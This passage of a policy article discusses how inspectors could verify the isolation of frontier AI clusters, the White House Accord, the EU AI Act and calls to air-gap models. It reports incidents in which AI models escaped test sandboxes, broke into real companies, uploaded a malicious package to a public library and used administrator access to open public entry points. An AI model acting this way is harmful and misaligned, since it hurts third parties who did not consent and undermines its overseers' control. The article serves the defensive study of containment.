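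There are also too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people would need about 16 months to check nearly every cable in a cluster of 100,000. They could trace a short list of boundary cables much sooner if they had the training and the company's permission.

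### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: companies run internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

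CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they aim for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are in place.

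The closest the published terms come to isolation is a requirement that the process due in December include monitoring to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This describes a result, which a company could try to achieve with software monitoring alone. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors may each check something different. A signatory that wanted its cables checked could write the isolation claim into the auditor's contract.

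The administration's other scheme, a voluntary review of models before release, is no easier to assess. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

For now, an auditor's most precise criteria are the developers' own statements. OpenAI, for example, has said that its frontier training has no live internet access and that Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds. An auditor can test both claims, and a failure would be hard to explain away. But vague claims give an auditor less to test, so companies have an incentive to be vague under this approach.

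Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity, including for the physical infrastructure the models run on, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't define "adequate" in terms of cables or links. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that the enforcement unit has roughly 36 people. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the Act sufficient to address the risk of rogue AI systems. By late August, however, no European authority had said publicly that a company had notified it of the 2026 incidents.

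### What a nuclear regulator can do

A US nuclear plant can't operate without a license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend or revoke. Under section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, owners must provide office space for the NRC's resident inspectors and give them the same unfettered access as regular plant employees. Anthropic offers METR something similar voluntarily and could presumably stop.

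The NRC decided on its own to send inspectors to Vogtle Unit 3, and the plant could not have operated within the rules until workers fixed the cable faults. METR could find and publish comparable faults at Anthropic, but Anthropic could keep the cluster running. The threat of bad publicity puts some pressure on a company to fix such faults, particularly if its shares trade publicly, but that pressure depends on readers understanding why the faults matter.

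The NRC also has detailed criteria, which AI inspectors lack. An AI regulator with the power to close a data center, but no rule more exact than "adequate cybersecurity", would either rarely use the power or use it arbitrarily. Writing a standard is therefore at least as urgent as creating a regulator. Lawsuits offer a partial substitute. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and the court process could force the company to hand over records that its chosen evaluators never see, though only long after the event.

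### Whether to disconnect frontier models by default

In October 2026 several hundred scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter about cyber-capable models, which can find and exploit software flaws. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and Infocom counted 499. They want developers to air-gap such models until an international body has set standards for connecting them safely. That body would also record containment failures and eventually publish them. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient.

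The letter is vague about whether air-gapping must be physical, the point that matters most to an inspector. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* quotes the letter's explanation of air-gapping as "disconnecting from the internet." NDTV took this to mean a physical cut, while dpa-AFX's definition includes logical isolation. Under the broader definition, OpenAI could argue that its firewall rules already comply.

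#### The case for disconnecting

Models from several companies broke out or strayed in 2026, and some of these failures were very rare in testing. Infocom reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs and found three in which its Claude models broke into real companies. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case. Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, so a team could watch 10,000 runs without seeing such a failure and reasonably conclude that its sandbox was safe. Leaving out the connection protects against rare failures as well as it does against common ones.

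The people harmed had not agreed to take part. In one of the Anthropic cases, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. A developer that disconnects a cluster unnecessarily can reconnect it later, but it can't undo a breach.

A missing cable is easier to verify than a firewall setting. Someone in another city can change a firewall setting in a second, and it can look the same the next day. To trust it, an inspector has to examine the rules, everyone who can edit them, and every service they allow through. An empty socket stays empty until someone plugs in a cable, and two inspectors who look at it will agree. If OpenAI's research cluster had had no outside connection in July, the agents could not have used their administrator access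 to open public entry points.

This argument is right, but it is easier to make about one cable than about a building, where an inspector still has to rule out every other connection. Disconnecting the building makes that task finite, because any live outside connection is then a violation and the inspector does not have to judge whether its settings are safe.

Security practitioners reached a similar view after the Hugging Face breach. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting company Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but a physical gap protects against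 careless engineers as well as dangerous models, so his explanation supports disconnection at least as much as it supports his doubts.

#### Lost realism

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that testers have to get a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what it can do, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). He and others suggest controlled access to realistic online environments. TNW points out that Irregular's own mistakes let models onto the internet, so the company has a stake in this debate. The argument still has merit, because a sealed test may underestimate a model's hacking ability, and a developer might then release the model with too few safeguards.

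Supporters of disconnection can answer that training and testing need different amounts of realism. OpenAI already trains its frontier models on stored web pages and considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluations. The remaining tests are meant to show what a model does to live systems. A developer could run them on a small, separate cluster, with consent from the owners of those systems and with staff ready to cut the connection, and leave the main cluster disconnected.

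Critics reply that a copy of the internet contains only what its builders thought to include. A model may also notice that the pages never change, and then behave differently than it would on the real internet. Better copies reduce both problems but don't remove them, so some live testing will probably still be necessary.

#### Engineering and slower staff

An air-gapped cluster needs its own package store, login service, clocks and repair tools, and staff have to check everything they carry in. Engineers inside can't use outside AI coding tools, so the developer has to run copies there, on accelerators that researchers also want. The SL5 draft also requires a specially built office and has staff work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. Pairing doubles the labor of each repair, but technicians' wages are small compared with the cost of an idle cluster.

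The loss of researchers' time is harder to dismiss, particularly if one company bears it alone, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objected. The letter's signatories want a common standard, which would spread the burden, but the companies have not yet agreed on one. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most at a developer close to automating AI research. At that stage, models already inside the boundary would do much of the work, so slow access for people would delay it less, but a developer would also be least willing to lose a month.

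#### Training across several sites

The SL5 draft hinders training across sites by capping the data that can leave a weight enclave, which is a defense against theft. Disconnection is less of an obstacle, because an owner worried mainly about models reaching the internet could join its sites with private fiber that touches no public network and train over it at full speed.

Connecting sites by private line would shift the burden to the inspector. The line may run for hundreds of kilometers through ducts and relay stations that other companies own, and nobody can walk all of it. Encryption at both ends protects the data from eavesdroppers, but the inspector also has to check the equipment at each site for a second connection and repeat the whole boundary inspection at every building on the line.
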